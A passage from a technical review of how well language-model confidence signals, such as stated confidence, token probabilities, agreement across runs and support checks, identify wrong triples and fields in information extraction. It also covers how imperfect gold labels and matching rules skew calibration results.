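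An extractor that correctly left the date of birth empty would lose credit, and high confidence in the empty field would count against its calibration. For the Louisiana label, by contrast, either category is reasonable, but no model can predict which one the annotators chose, so even a good extractor should have low confidence in matching the label. If a model states high confidence, its confidence may instead be about whether Louisiana is a place.

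When Goh and Mueller corrected the financial dataset for their own benchmark, they removed five ambiguous fields and merged the two fields for places. They used the errors of leading models to help find bad labels, which is efficient but can favour those models. If a model's answer matches a false label, it doesn't count as an error, so the label is less likely to be rechecked.

### How the matching rule changes the grade

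Even with perfect labels, a grader has to decide whether a returned triple matches one of them. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) examined twelve systems and benchmarks for extracting facts from cyberattack reports. Only five of the publications described their matching rule well enough to reproduce it, and four gave none.

They then graded one set of predictions under seven rules. F1 was 0.16 with exact matching and 0.70 with a lenient measure of similarity in meaning. The numbers of predicted and gold triples were fixed, so precision must also have risen more than fourfold. The model's confidence in each triple would have stayed the same, so it could look extremely overconfident under one rule and nearly calibrated under another.

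The matching rule can also change which system looks best. Hakim and Song scored the output of ten systems on 50 documents under eight rules, and 11 of the 45 pairs of systems changed order at least once. GraphRAG scored zero under exact matching because its relations are freely worded, but 0.41 when only the subject and object had to match.

Hakim and Song checked which rules agree with people, using 378 cases in which three reviewers had decided whether a triple matched a reference graph. Ten mechanical rules, including some that compared meanings or checked whether one statement implies another, agreed with the reviewers in only 60% to 71% of cases. The strict rule missed 40% of the matches that people accepted. A language model acting as judge agreed in 86% of cases, but that figure comes from the study that created the cases, not from a new test. They also cite biomedical research in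 which eight model judges were right less than half the time, so a judge needs testing on the kind of text it will grade.

### Human grading and its limits

Matching triples by hand lets graders accept different wordings of the same fact. Yamamoto, Kabal and colleagues did this in *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts* because the gold labels mostly used single verbs as predicates, while some extractors wrote longer phrases. They graded only three abstracts and report no measure of agreement between graders, so it's unclear whether other people would have accepted the same matches.

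Many triples are partly right, which makes them hard to mark as simply right or wrong. Lamichhane and Yue (2026), in *TripleGrader*, edited the output of four language models until it matched two existing sets of gold triples, one from a code of ethics and one from biomedical texts. They left 10% to 32% of each model's triples unchanged, corrected 53% to 71%, partly to follow the naming conventions of the gold labels, and deleted 8% to 34%. Whether the corrected triples count as wrong depends on how much difference from the gold triples the grader allows.

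Their software lets people grade each triple from 0 to 10 and hides other people's grades until they have given their own. It measures agreement with a weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The disagreement between two grades is the square of their difference, divided by 100. Grades of 9 and 8 have a disagreement of 0.01, and grades of 9 and 2 have a disagreement of 0.49.

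Kappa can be low even when graders mostly agree. In an illustration by Lamichhane and Yue, three graders score four triples, and 11 of the 12 grades are between 7 and 10. The other grade is a 3, and kappa falls to −0.32. Because the other grades vary so little, the disagreement expected by chance is small, and the single low grade is enough to push the actual disagreement above it. The moderate kappas of the model judges are therefore hard to interpret without the share of cases on which they agreed.

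Reviewers can agree closely when the question is narrow. Heng and colleagues showed five reviewers the text, the triple and the definition of the relation, and asked only whether the triple was correct. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure of agreement, was 0.88. The researchers accepted a triple only if all five reviewers marked it correct, which kept 79% of the triples that at least one reviewer had accepted. A majority vote would have kept 94%. Requiring a unanimous vote makes sense for adding facts to a benchmark, but in a calibration test it would count every disputed triple as wrong and exaggerate the model's overconfidence.

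### How much overconfidence bad labels could explain

The regrading by Lin and colleagues allows a rough estimate. The first row of the table uses the original labels, and each later row counts more of the doubtful triples as right. In the last row, triples also count as right if their subject or object had no counterpart in the gold labels.

| Triples that count as right | Precision, Qwen3.5-27B | Precision, GPT-4.1 |
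|---|---|---|
| Those that match the gold labels | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Also those the text supports but the labels lack | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Also every mismatch of convention | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Also every triple without a counterpart | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Suppose both models stated a mean confidence of 0.90, which is within the range that Qian's models nearly always used. Accepting the missing facts would reduce the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.48 to 0.36 for Qwen and from 0.59 to 0.48 for GPT-4.1. Bad labels would explain about a quarter of Qwen's overconfidence and a fifth of GPT-4.1's. If the models were less confident, bad labels would explain a larger share, which for Qwen would be over 40% at a mean of 0.70. Even the last row, which is far too generous, leaves gaps of about 0.18 for Qwen and 0.27 for GPT-4.1 at a mean of 0.90. Unless the judges missed many supported facts, most of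 the overconfidence in this example is real.

For a better estimate, people would need to grade a random sample of returned triples at each level of stated confidence, including those already marked right. With 100 triples per level, the standard error of accuracy would be at most 0.05. Two people should grade each triple independently, with a third to settle disagreements. All graders should see the full passage and the definition of the predicate, but not the model's confidence or the gold label.

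The graders should also record separately whether the passage supports the fact in any reasonable wording and whether the predicate is the right one in the schema. If triples with a stated confidence of 0.95 were right about 95% of the time on the first question but only 60% on the second, the model's confidence would be reliable for what the text states but not for how the annotators would record it. If accuracy were near 60% on both, better labels wouldn't help, and the confidence scores would need correcting.

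## How the confidence signals compare on the same extractions

Imperfect labels distort a comparison less when every signal scores the same triples, because a missing gold label then counts against stated confidence, token probabilities and a support check alike. Few extraction studies do this, and the earliest tested only one signal from the language model.

### Two early tests

In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for a confidence from 1 to 100 with each answer on 14 extraction datasets. They published calibration results for seven of the datasets, one per task type. For comparison, they trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on each task and used the probability it gave to its chosen label as its confidence. Four of the tasks form a sequence from labelling one entity to full extraction.

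| Task | ChatGPT's F1 | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | ECE, ChatGPT | ECE, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the type of a marked entity | 0.856 | 0.888 | 0.828 | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| Find entities and their types | 0.672 | 0.864 | 0.785 | 0.204 | 0.052 |
| Name the relation between two marked entities | 0.425 | 0.868 | 0.839 | 0.460 | 0.023 |
| Find entities and the relations between them | 0.045 | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.745 | 0.020 |

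ChatGPT's mean confidence stayed between 0.76 and 0.89 while its F1 fell from 0.856 to 0.045, so the rise in ECE mostly reflects how hard the tasks were. On the last task, the closest to extracting triples, ChatGPT was slightly more confident when it was wrong, so the significant gap Li and colleagues describe between its confidence in correct and incorrect predictions did not appear there.

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested GPT-4o on 350 reports about hacking campaigns, averaging 3,009 words each. They computed confidence by multiplying the token probabilities in each part of the JSON output, so their results don't measure stated confidence. ECE ranged from 0.13 for attack techniques to 0.28 for vulnerabilities. Worked examples in the prompt raised it for all four kinds of entity. Fine-tuning lowered it to 0.18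 for vulnerabilities but raised it for the other three, including from 0.25 to 0.48 for campaigns.

For attack techniques, they report a Brier score of 0.46 and an ECE of 0.13, but with ten bins, that ECE implies a Brier score of at most about 0.43. Either they used fewer bins or they computed the two measures on different items.

Newer models are still overconfident, but on some extractions their stated confidence separates correct triples from incorrect ones much better than ChatGPT's did in 2023.

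### Several signals on one set of triples

The most direct comparison is by Lin and colleagues, who used the triples that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 extracted from Wikipedia passages. By the benchmark's labels, 58% of Qwen's 8,696 verifiable triples were wrong, and 69% of GPT-4.1's 8,440. The researchers ranked each set by these scores:

- the confidence that the extractor stated;
- the product of the token probabilities for the subject, predicate and object;
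- a support check, in which another model read the document, the schema and one triple, answered yes or no, and supplied its probability of "no";
- a trained scorer, which combined 86 features of each triple.

GPT-4.1-mini checked Qwen's triples, and Qwen3.5-27B checked GPT-4.1's. Neither checker received the extractor's confidence, reasoning or choice of evidence. The trained scorer used gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Its features included 36 from token probabilities and seven from stated confidence, and most of the others described the entities and the structure of the output. Lin and colleagues always tested it on documents they had left out of its training.

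They then simulated a reviewer who checks the most doubtful triples and recognizes every error. The tables show how many errors the reviewer would find. The figures for a random order follow from the error rates.

| Qwen3.5-27B's triples, ranked by | AUROC | First 10% (869) | First 20% (1,739) | First 30% (2,608) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.500 | 504 | 1,008 | 1,511 |
| Token probability | 0.631 | 758 | 1,417 | 1,992 |
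| Stated confidence | 0.754 | 791 | 1,521 | 2,212 |
| Support check | 0.783 | 825 | 1,599 | 2,325 |
| Trained scorer | 0.873 | 859 | 1,681 | 2,441 |
| Trained scorer with support check | 0.892 | 858 | 1,697 | 2,489 |
| Perfect order | 1.000 | 869 | 1,739 | 2,608 |

| GPT-4.1's triples, ranked by | AUROC | First 10% (844) | First 20% (1,688) | First 30% (2,532) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.500 | 585 | 1,170 | 1,755 |
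| Token probability | 0.631 | 772 | 1,476 | 2,144 |
| Stated confidence | 0.792 | 808 | 1,575 | 2,314 |
| Support check | 0.846 | 840 | 1,678 | 2,507 |
| Trained scorer | 0.874 | 831 | 1,655 | 2,437 |
| Trained scorer with support check | 0.926 | 840 | 1,681 | 2,518 |
| Perfect order | 1.000 | 844 | 1,688 | 2,532 |

Stated confidence beat token probability at every budget, and the support check beat stated confidence. Token probability probably did worse in part because multiplying the probabilities of individual tokens penalizes long names.

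On GPT-4.1's triples, the support check found more errors than the trained scorer at all three budgets, although its AUROC was lower. AUROC includes pairs of triples that the reviewer never reaches, so a user with a fixed budget should compare the errors found within that budget.

Stated confidence also produces many ties. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different confidence values when classifying the sentences in a standard test set. Lin and colleagues broke ties with an arbitrary fixed rule, so breaking them with a second signal might improve on their figures for stated confidence.

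### Why a small budget is easy to spend well

When most triples are wrong, even a mediocre score can fill a short review list with errors. Of the 869 Qwen triples with the lowest stated confidence, 91% were wrong. The trained scorer raised that to 99%, or 859 errors, so even a perfect score could have found only ten more. In general, as long as there are more errors than places on the list,

errors a better ranking could add = places on the list × share of listed triples that are right

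The same score would look much worse on the output of a more accurate extractor. Suppose 40% of wrong triples and 5% of correct ones get a low score.

| | 600 of 1,000 triples wrong | 100 of 1,000 triples wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong triples with a low score | 240 | 40 |
| Right triples with a low score | 20 | 45 |
| Share of low-scoring triples that are wrong | 92% | 47% |

AUROC would be the same in both columns, but someone reviewing the more accurate extractor's output would spend over half their time on correct triples.

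To test how the signals compare when extraction is more accurate, Lin and colleagues removed wrong triples until 80% of the rest were right, leaving the scores unchanged. When 10% of the triples in the full sets were reviewed, adding the support check to the trained scorer found one fewer error for Qwen and nine more for GPT-4.1. On the reduced sets, it found 22 more for Qwen and 56 more for GPT-4.1. For GPT-4.1, that is about one extra error for every six triples reviewed. Better confidence scores should therefore become more valuable as extractors improve.

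Even checking triples in a good order can leave many errors in the graph. If a reviewer checked 30% of Qwen's triples in order of stated confidence, 46% of the unchecked triples would still be wrong. With a perfect ranking, 40% would still be wrong. At error rates like these, a user needs a better extractor or has to check many more triples before accepting the rest unread.

Larger budgets also leave more room to improve the ranking. At a 50% budget, the trained scorer missed 612 Qwen errors and 316 GPT-4.1 errors that a perfect ranking would have caught. The support check reduced those numbers to 495 and 136.

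### When a support check is worth its tokens

The support check used an average of 672 tokens for each of GPT-4.1's triples, or about 5.7 million in all. At a 20% budget, it found 103 more errors than stated confidence did, or one extra error for about every 55,000 tokens. A user who already had the trained scorer would have gained less. Lin and colleagues estimate that the check would then use about 199,000 tokens for each human review saved at a 20% budget, and 69,000 at 30%. The check is therefore most useful to people who have no labelled triples for training a scorer.

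Its advantage over the trained scorer mostly carried over to new documents. On two further sets of 500 documents, it caught 31 or 32 more errors than the scorer for GPT-4.1 at a 20% budget, and about 60 more at 30%. For Qwen, it caught 22 to 40 more at 30%, but the gains at 20% were too small to distinguish from chance. Lin and colleagues had decided in advance that their hypothesis required a gain in all four combinations of extractor and budget, so they count it as unconfirmed.

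The check worked better on GPT-4.1's triples, perhaps because that model's errors were easier to recognize. Each extractor had its own checker, which could have caused the difference, but a similar gap remained when a single model from another company, Kimi K2.5, checked both sets on 100 documents.

More specific questions didn't help. Separate checks of the relation and the evidence found anywhere from eight fewer errors to two more than a reworded version of the general check, and used 22% more tokens.

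Finding more errors also didn't always produce a better graph. A reviewer can correct a triple if the gold labels contain the intended fact, but can only delete a spurious one. In the simulated review of GPT-4.1's triples at a 20% budget, adding the support check raised the number of errors corrected or deleted from 1,658 to 1,685. But the number corrected fell from 345 to 288, because the check moved more spurious triples to the front. The precision of the finished graph fell by about a third of a percentage point.

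Part of the trained scorer's lead may come from how the benchmark was labeled. The scorer's features include how often each relation occurs in the output, so it could learn to give low scores to relations that annotators seldom recorded, even where the text supports them. That would help it predict the benchmark's grades, but not whether the passage supports a triple. Grading the same triples by hand against the passage would show how much of the lead remains.

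### Checking entities instead of triples

A single wrong entity can spoil many triples, so Lin and colleagues ranked entities for review by multiplying the chance that an entity is wrong by the number of triples that contain it. On graphs that combined about 500 documents each, this ranking left 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points more of the original errors than checking triples alone at a 20% review budget.

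The rule fails because correcting an entity repairs a triple only if nothing else in it is wrong, and wrong triples in combined graphs often have a second error. Suppose one triple has a 60% chance that both its subject and its predicate are wrong, and another has a 40% chance that only its subject is wrong. A reviewer following the rule would correct the first subject, but that triple would still have the wrong predicate. Correcting the second subject instead would have a 40% chance of repairing its triple.

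Ranking entities by the chance that they are the only fault left 1.2 to 1.8 points fewer errors than checking triples alone. On 300 documents from another benchmark, DWIE, this ranking left 15 fewer errors for Qwen but five more for GPT-4.1.

### Stated confidence and agreement on cyberattack reports

Qian compared stated confidence with agreement over five resampled runs, using the hacking groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques that two inexpensive models extracted from reports. The table gives ECE on the larger set of 222 reports and the gain in precision on the 93 test reports. The gain is the precision of the highest-scoring 30% of items minus the precision of all items. The last column ranks items by how often their names appear in the report, which requires no model.

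| Model and entities | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | Gain, stated | Gain, agreement | Gain, name count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, groups | 0.652 | 0.253 | 0.042 | 0.179 | 0.367 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, vulnerabilities | 0.938 | 0.158 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.084 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, techniques | 0.675 | 0.329 | 0.066 | 0.153 | −0.034 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, groups | 0.534 | 0.259 | 0.319 | 0.225 | 0.340 |
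| GLM-5.3-Flash, vulnerabilities | 0.851 | 0.165 | 0.109 | 0.131 | 0.082 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, techniques | 0.694 | 0.244 | 0.076 | 0.157 | −0.063 |

Stated confidence was far too high throughout, averaging 80 to over 90 out of 100 for items that were mostly wrong. Agreement was much better calibrated, but its advantage is smaller than the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) suggests. Only about 6% of the vulnerabilities were right, so giving all of them low scores would also produce a low ECE without helping a reviewer find the correct ones.

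The gains in precision are better evidence that agreement is useful. Before running the study, Qian set a target gain of 0.10. Agreement reached it in all six test cases, and stated confidence reached it in two. The gain of 0.12 for vulnerabilities is close to the maximum. If 5% of items are right and all of them are in the top 30%, precision rises only from 5% overall to 17% in that group. In Qian's simulation, a person who read the 20% of vulnerabilities with the highest agreement would see 96% of the right ones.

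Unlike the reviewer in Lin and colleagues' simulation, this one is looking for the few items worth keeping. When about 95% of the items are wrong, it makes more sense to start at the top of the ranking. This worked poorly for hacking groups, where 11 of the first 13 items were wrong. The models had repeatedly returned the same groups from the wrong context across runs.

For the hacking groups that GLM-5.3-Flash named, stated confidence beat agreement on both the test reports and the larger set, where the gains were 0.328 for stated confidence and 0.298 for agreement. Qian's explanation is that the model's stated confidence partly reflects how central a group is to the report. After Qian allowed for how often each name appeared, GLM's stated confidence in groups still correlated with correctness (0.187), while DeepSeek's did not. For agreement, the correlation was 0.30 to 0.43 in every case.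 Individual gains can vary a lot, however. DeepSeek's gain from agreement for groups was 0.405 on the larger set and 0.179 on the test set.

Counting names did even better for groups, because a report usually repeats the name of the group it is about. It failed for techniques, which reports often describe without using the standard term. Averaging the ranks from the name count and agreement was best or tied for best in five of the six cases.

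Qian also had the two models check the hacking groups they had extracted by asking if each was related to the attack. DeepSeek answered yes for 93.3% of the right groups and 92.5% of the wrong ones that the report mentioned, so its check barely distinguished them. GLM's rates were 87.1% and 50.1%. Its check alone had a gain of 0.371, and multiplying the check by agreement raised that to 0.413, the best result for groups from either model. These results are a reason to test a support check on a few known background mentions before relying on it.

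Qian repeated the calibration test with GPT-6.1-Sol, the most recent flagship model in any of these comparisons. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.63 to 0.94, no better than that of the cheaper models. For hacking groups, combining name count and agreement gave a gain of 0.454 with this model, the largest in the study. The test covers only one flagship model in one field, but it is evidence against assuming that a stronger model's stated confidence will be well calibrated.

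On 30 newer reports, the top 30% was again more precise than the full set in all six cases, but thresholds from the older reports no longer worked. Qian had to reset them using the distribution of scores in the new reports, which requires no labels.

### Invoice fields and damaged documents

*Beyond Logprobs* compared three simple signals as baselines for its trained classifier. GPT-4o extracted 267 invoice fields, and 71 were wrong.

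| Signal | AUROC | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.146 |
| Mean token log-probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.145 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.138 |

Because so few fields are wrong, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, and the differences in AUROC among the three signals could easily be due to chance. The difference in ECE between agreement and token probability is more convincing. All three AURCs are about halfway between 0.27, the expected value for a random ranking of the fields, and 0.04, the value for a perfect ranking.

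The paper calls all three signals failures partly because a threshold of 0.5 accepts nearly every field. But a user could set a higher threshold or review the lowest-scoring fifth of fields. The trained models' low AURCs are a better argument against the baselines.

Averaging also seems to discard much of the information in token probabilities. A classifier trained on the type of field and 14 statistics about the probabilities from two readings of each invoice had an AUROC of 0.880, compared with 0.705 for the mean probability. The statistics included the lowest probability in each reading as well as the average. The classifier also had the advantage of a second reading and labelled examples, so the gain isn't due only to using more statistics than the mean.

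*Can You Trust the Confidence?* (2026) introduces ConfBench, a much larger test of stated confidence and token probabilities. Its creators argue that existing benchmarks contain too many clean documents, so models make too few errors for calibration to be measured. They therefore damaged documents on purpose. The dataset's description, *FCC Invoices Verified Augmented*, lists 75 invoices for broadcast advertising, each with up to 18 versions that imitate faults such as folds, stains, shadows and bad photocopying. Seven models produced more than 70,000 graded values from these 1,346 versions.

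Calibration ranged from nearly perfect to severely overconfident. Within the Claude family, more capable models had better confidence scores, but across companies the number of parameters was a poor guide to their quality. Giving a model both the image and the machine-read text improved its scores. Using only the probability of a value's first token consistently worked better than averaging the probabilities of all its tokens. This makes sense for a name or an amount, because the first token often largely determines the rest.

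These results are encouraging for forms, but the benchmark's 70,000 values come from only 75 underlying invoices, so they are far from independent. Many of the errors presumably come from text that is hard to read, and confidence scores may flag a smudged digit more reliably than a misinterpreted pronoun. Good confidence scores on stained invoices therefore don't show that a model would assign low confidence to the false triple about Orla's job.

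### Why the results disagree

Two of the studies report AUROC for several signals on the same extractions.

| Extractions | Share wrong | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, triples | 58% | 0.754 | 0.631 | not tested | 0.783 |
| GPT-4.1, triples | 69% | 0.792 | 0.631 | not tested | 0.846 |
| GPT-4o, invoice fields | 27% | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.744 | not tested |

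Stated confidence looks useful in Lin and colleagues' study and terrible in Qian's, partly because Lin and colleagues report ranking while Qian's study emphasizes calibration. Recalibration can fix poor calibration but not poor ranking, so Harikrishnan and colleagues chose between versions of their scorer by AUROC, a measure of ranking, and left calibration for later.

That doesn't explain everything, because DeepSeek's stated confidence also ranked items poorly. The kind of error may also matter. Qian's models mostly returned background mentions, and a model that checks only whether a name appears in the text will give all of them high confidence. Many of the errors in the Wikipedia triples involve choosing between relations, and the model may be less confident when that choice is close.

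Agreement between runs also means something different for forms than for triples, because a form asks for the same fields in every run, while a run may leave out a triple as unimportant. Qian's results suggest that this can help if unimportant triples count as wrong, but not if a user wants every supported fact.

The studies calculated token probability differently. Lin and colleagues multiplied the probabilities across a whole triple, *Beyond Logprobs* averaged them within a single value, and ConfBench favours the first token's probability. The 0.631 for triples therefore shows only that one formula is weak, and a better one might match stated confidence.

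The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of signal. On the same reports, stated confidence improved precision for hacking groups by 0.319 with GLM-5.3-Flash and by 0.042 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Combining results across models can hide such differences. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) tested a score called P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. Its overall AUROC looked stable between English and Chinese questions, but it fell in four of the five models individually. The study also found that scores were most trustworthy for retrieving facts and giving structured answers, and least for free description, which is a good sign for extraction.

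A confidence signal can fail on a new kind of document even when the model stays the same. One version of Harikrishnan and colleagues' scorer used only simple statistics about token probabilities. Its AUROC for extracted values was 0.730 on familiar documents but 0.451 on shareholder notices, which is worse than guessing.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

None of these studies measures resampling agreement on triples with gold labels, or the ECE of stated confidence on them. A single experiment could do both. It would start with documents that contain a form as well as prose, such as annual reports with tables, and have several models extract fields from one and triples from the other. The researchers would keep the triples from one run of each model and score those same triples by every method:

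1. stated confidence, with one fixed wording;
2. token probabilities, using the product, the mean, the lowest value and the first token;
3. agreement over ten further runs, after merging equivalent names and predicates;
4. support checks by the extractor itself and by a model from another company;
5. scorers trained on 100, 500 and 2,000 labelled triples from other documents.

The fixed wording matters because calibration results are sensitive to the protocol, as Kim and Kang (2026) argue in *Asking Is Not Enough*. People would grade the triples without seeing any scores. With 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong triples per model, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.77 would be about 0.01, small enough to detect the differences that *Beyond Logprobs* couldn't.

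To isolate the effect of the error rate, the researchers could randomly remove right or wrong triples until 5%, 20% or 50% were wrong, then count the errors found at each budget. They should also report the tokens each method used, because ten more extraction runs and a support check can use very different amounts. If agreement beat stated confidence on fields but not on triples from the same documents, the likely reason would be that the model chooses which facts to list as triples. If the ranking of the signals instead changed from model to model, users would have to test the signals on their own extractor.

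Lin and colleagues have published numerical features for their triples, including some derived from stated confidence, along with reference outputs. If the features include the original confidence scores, no new model calls are needed to calculate the missing ECE, or to recalibrate the scores on half of the documents and test them on the other half.

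## Whether stated confidence responds to what the text says

A confidence score can rank triples well without depending on how strongly the text supports them. In Qian's tests, counting names ranked hacking groups well, even though a name count ignores what the sentences mean. A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the score changes. If the Hexel Labs passage read "Her brother Tomas may be its chief engineer", confidence that he has the job should fall. If it stayed at 0.90, the model might be responding only to "Tomas" and "chief engineer" appearing in the same sentence.

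### Adding one sentence to a report

Qian ran such a test on 45 targets with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, adding one sentence to each report in the report's style. The sentence either made a false claim about the attack, mentioned a fake vulnerability while marking it as unrelated to the case, or retracted a true claim.

| Added sentence | Result | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
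| Falsely links a vulnerability to the attack | Model accepts the link | 95.6% | 100% |
| Falsely attributes the attack to an organization | Model accepts the organization | 73.3% | 95.6% |
| Mentions a fake vulnerability, marked as unrelated | Model links it to the attack anyway | 26.7% | 4.5% |
| Retracts the true vulnerability | Model drops it | 34.1% | 76.2% |

The confidence scores were of little use for identifying errors. Mean stated confidence in the fake items was 98.0 out of 100 for DeepSeek and 85.6 for GLM. Qian describes these scores as indistinguishable from the models' confidence in the true items. Agreement over five runs on the fake items averaged 0.892 for both models. Even when DeepSeek wrongly linked a vulnerability that the text marked as unrelated, its stated confidence averaged 98.1.

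Qian concludes that confidence can set the order of review but can't establish truth, reasoning that if it measured truth, "sentences that change the facts should change the scores". But adding a sentence to a report changes only what the report says, not which vulnerability the attackers used.

### Confidence in the text and confidence in the fact

An extractor is supposed to report what the text asserts, so accepting a plainly stated false claim can be faithful extraction. By that standard, GLM responded correctly in at least 76% of cases in all four tests. DeepSeek did well on false links to vulnerabilities, but it linked the vulnerability marked as "unrelated" in about a quarter of cases and kept the retracted vulnerability in about two-thirds. The first error is the clearer failure, because nothing in the report supports that link. After a retraction, the report still contains the original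 claim, so an extractor might reasonably return the vulnerability with a lower score. Qian doesn't report whether confidence fell when the models kept the retracted vulnerability.

Other models also follow altered text closely. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) reversed the main result in the abstracts of 250 cancer trials and asked three commercial models whether each trial had succeeded. The models' answers matched the altered abstract 96% to 99% of the time. Adding the original paper's identifier, which might have led them to answer from the real result, lowered this by at most about one percentage point. The study didn't measure confidence, but it suggests that models normally accept a false sentence in a text they are asked to classify.

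A number such as 98 could therefore be a good answer to "Does the report say this?" and a bad answer to "Is this true?" The two are related by

P(true) = P(text says it) × P(true, if the text says it) + P(text doesn't say it) × P(true, if the text doesn't say it)

Suppose a model is 95% sure that a passage gives 2011 as Hexel Labs' founding year. If such statements are right 90% of the time, and 2011 has a 10% chance of being right when the passage doesn't give that year, the chance that the company was founded in 2011 is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.86. If the passage came from a source that is right only half the time, the chance would be 0.48. The model's reading of the passage is the same in both cases. Estimating the source's reliability takes outside evidence, such as a company register or the source's record on other facts.

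In Qian's test, the false sentences looked like the rest of the report. A model that assigned high confidence to statements in such reports because the reports are usually right could be well calibrated on ordinary reports and still fail on every sentence that Qian had made false.

The text itself may also express doubt. The extraction prompt in *MedRAGChecker* (2026) puts that doubt in the predicate, as in (Drug A, may cause, Side effect X), and the one in *Enoki* (2026) asks for an attributed claim and its attribution as separate triples. A model can then be 99% confident that the text says "may cause" without being confident that the drug causes the side effect. If the schema allows only "causes", the doubt is lost unless the confidence score reflects it.

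This matters most where texts often deny or qualify things. In the patient records used for *ClinicalBench* (2026), 618 of 3,943 links to clinical facts (15.7%) concerned conditions that were absent, possible, in the past or otherwise not plainly present. The benchmark's classifier for these categories made 20 errors on a sample of 189 mentions. In 11 of them, it labelled a condition as merely possible because a phrase such as "likely" or "concerning for" was nearby, although physicians judged the condition to be present.

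### Whether the score moves at all

The "unrelated" label did change what the models in Qian's test returned. In a control version, which plainly said that the attackers had used the fake vulnerability, DeepSeek linked the vulnerability to the attack in 86.7% of cases and GLM in 97.8%. With the label, those rates fell to 26.7% and 4.5%.

That makes the scores hard to interpret, because a model that follows the label leaves the item out, and an omitted item has no score. The remaining scores come only from cases in which the label failed, where high confidence is expected. They show that a user can't rely on stated confidence to catch these errors, but not how the model would have scored the items it left out. Qian also reports that stated confidence in accepted items ranged from 58 to 98 across the tests. A score of 58 is far below the 80 to 100 that these models nearly always state, so confidence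 may have fallen in some conditions.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) avoided this problem by requiring a score every time. Nazzal invented 45 cases in which a patient's memory problems might come from Alzheimer's disease or from depression, varied the evidence, and showed each case to GPT-4.1 nano with three versions of the prompt. Across all strengths of evidence, stated confidence averaged 81% when the information was clear, 77% when it conflicted and 71% when some was missing.

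The confidence scores moved in the right direction, but not far enough. In cases designed to favour neither diagnosis, confidence averaged 68%, when about 50% would have been appropriate. When moderate evidence for Alzheimer's came with conflicting signs, the model was right 44% of the time but stated 73% confidence. Each combination of conditions had only three cases, and the model was small, but the results are evidence that stated confidence responds to the text.

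Irrelevant text can also raise a model's confidence. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a question and a passage containing the answer, then added two more passages. Irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence. Contradictory ones left it about the same but made calibration much worse. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) similarly found that the same partial reasoning received higher confidence on average when unrelated context surrounded it. If extraction works the same way, a triple from a long report could receive higher confidence than the same triple from a short report with identical support.

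Liu and colleagues want a model to fall back on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other. That may suit a system that answers questions about the world, but an extractor that did this would replace the text's claims with its own.

### Suggestibility

Wang and Stengel-Eskin, who designed DINCO to correct for suggestibility, expected suggestibility to be strongest when a model has little knowledge of a topic. They tested this with Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. For each question, they added up the model's confidence in its answer and in several alternatives, adjusting for duplicates. If the model's confidence reflected the limits of its knowledge, the total should be near 1 when its answer was right and near 0 when it was wrong. If the model had firm misconceptions, the total should be similar for right and wrong answers. If it was suggestible, the total should be higher when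 its answer was wrong, because it would assign confidence to several incompatible answers.

The mean and median totals were higher for wrong answers. But many wrong answers had a total near zero, so suggestibility explains only some of the overconfidence. The experiment measured the probability of "Yes" instead of a written number, and it gave the model no passage to consult.

Suggestibility can't explain why Qian's models accepted the plain false statements, because the reports did contain them. It is more likely to affect a support check on something the passage doesn't mention, such as the headcount of 40.

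*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* found a related bias in every model it tested. The models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when the user supplied it. An extractor that scores its triples as it writes them is also rating answers presented as its own.

### Confidence that barely depends on the answer or the reasoning

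Another possibility is that the model's stated confidence depends mostly on the question and little on the answer it has just written. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, found evidence of this in two text-only models. When they kept each question fixed and swapped in different answers, the probabilities of the possible confidence scores hardly changed in many cases.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to models that read images. The model described the image and reasoned about it before answering a mathematics question. The researchers replaced one part at a time and compared the probabilities of the scores from 0 to 10 before and after. They measured the change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table shows how often the divergence was 0.1 or less, meaning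 that the swap made almost no difference.

| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | Same model after calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82% to 90% |
| Reasoning | 18% to 23% | 34% to 48% |
| Answer | 58% to 72% | 78% to 89% |

Hiding more of the preceding text from the model lowered its confidence slightly, but hiding all of it raised confidence again. The researchers also compared confidence just before and just after the model wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the trained one, and it did not consistently fall in either.

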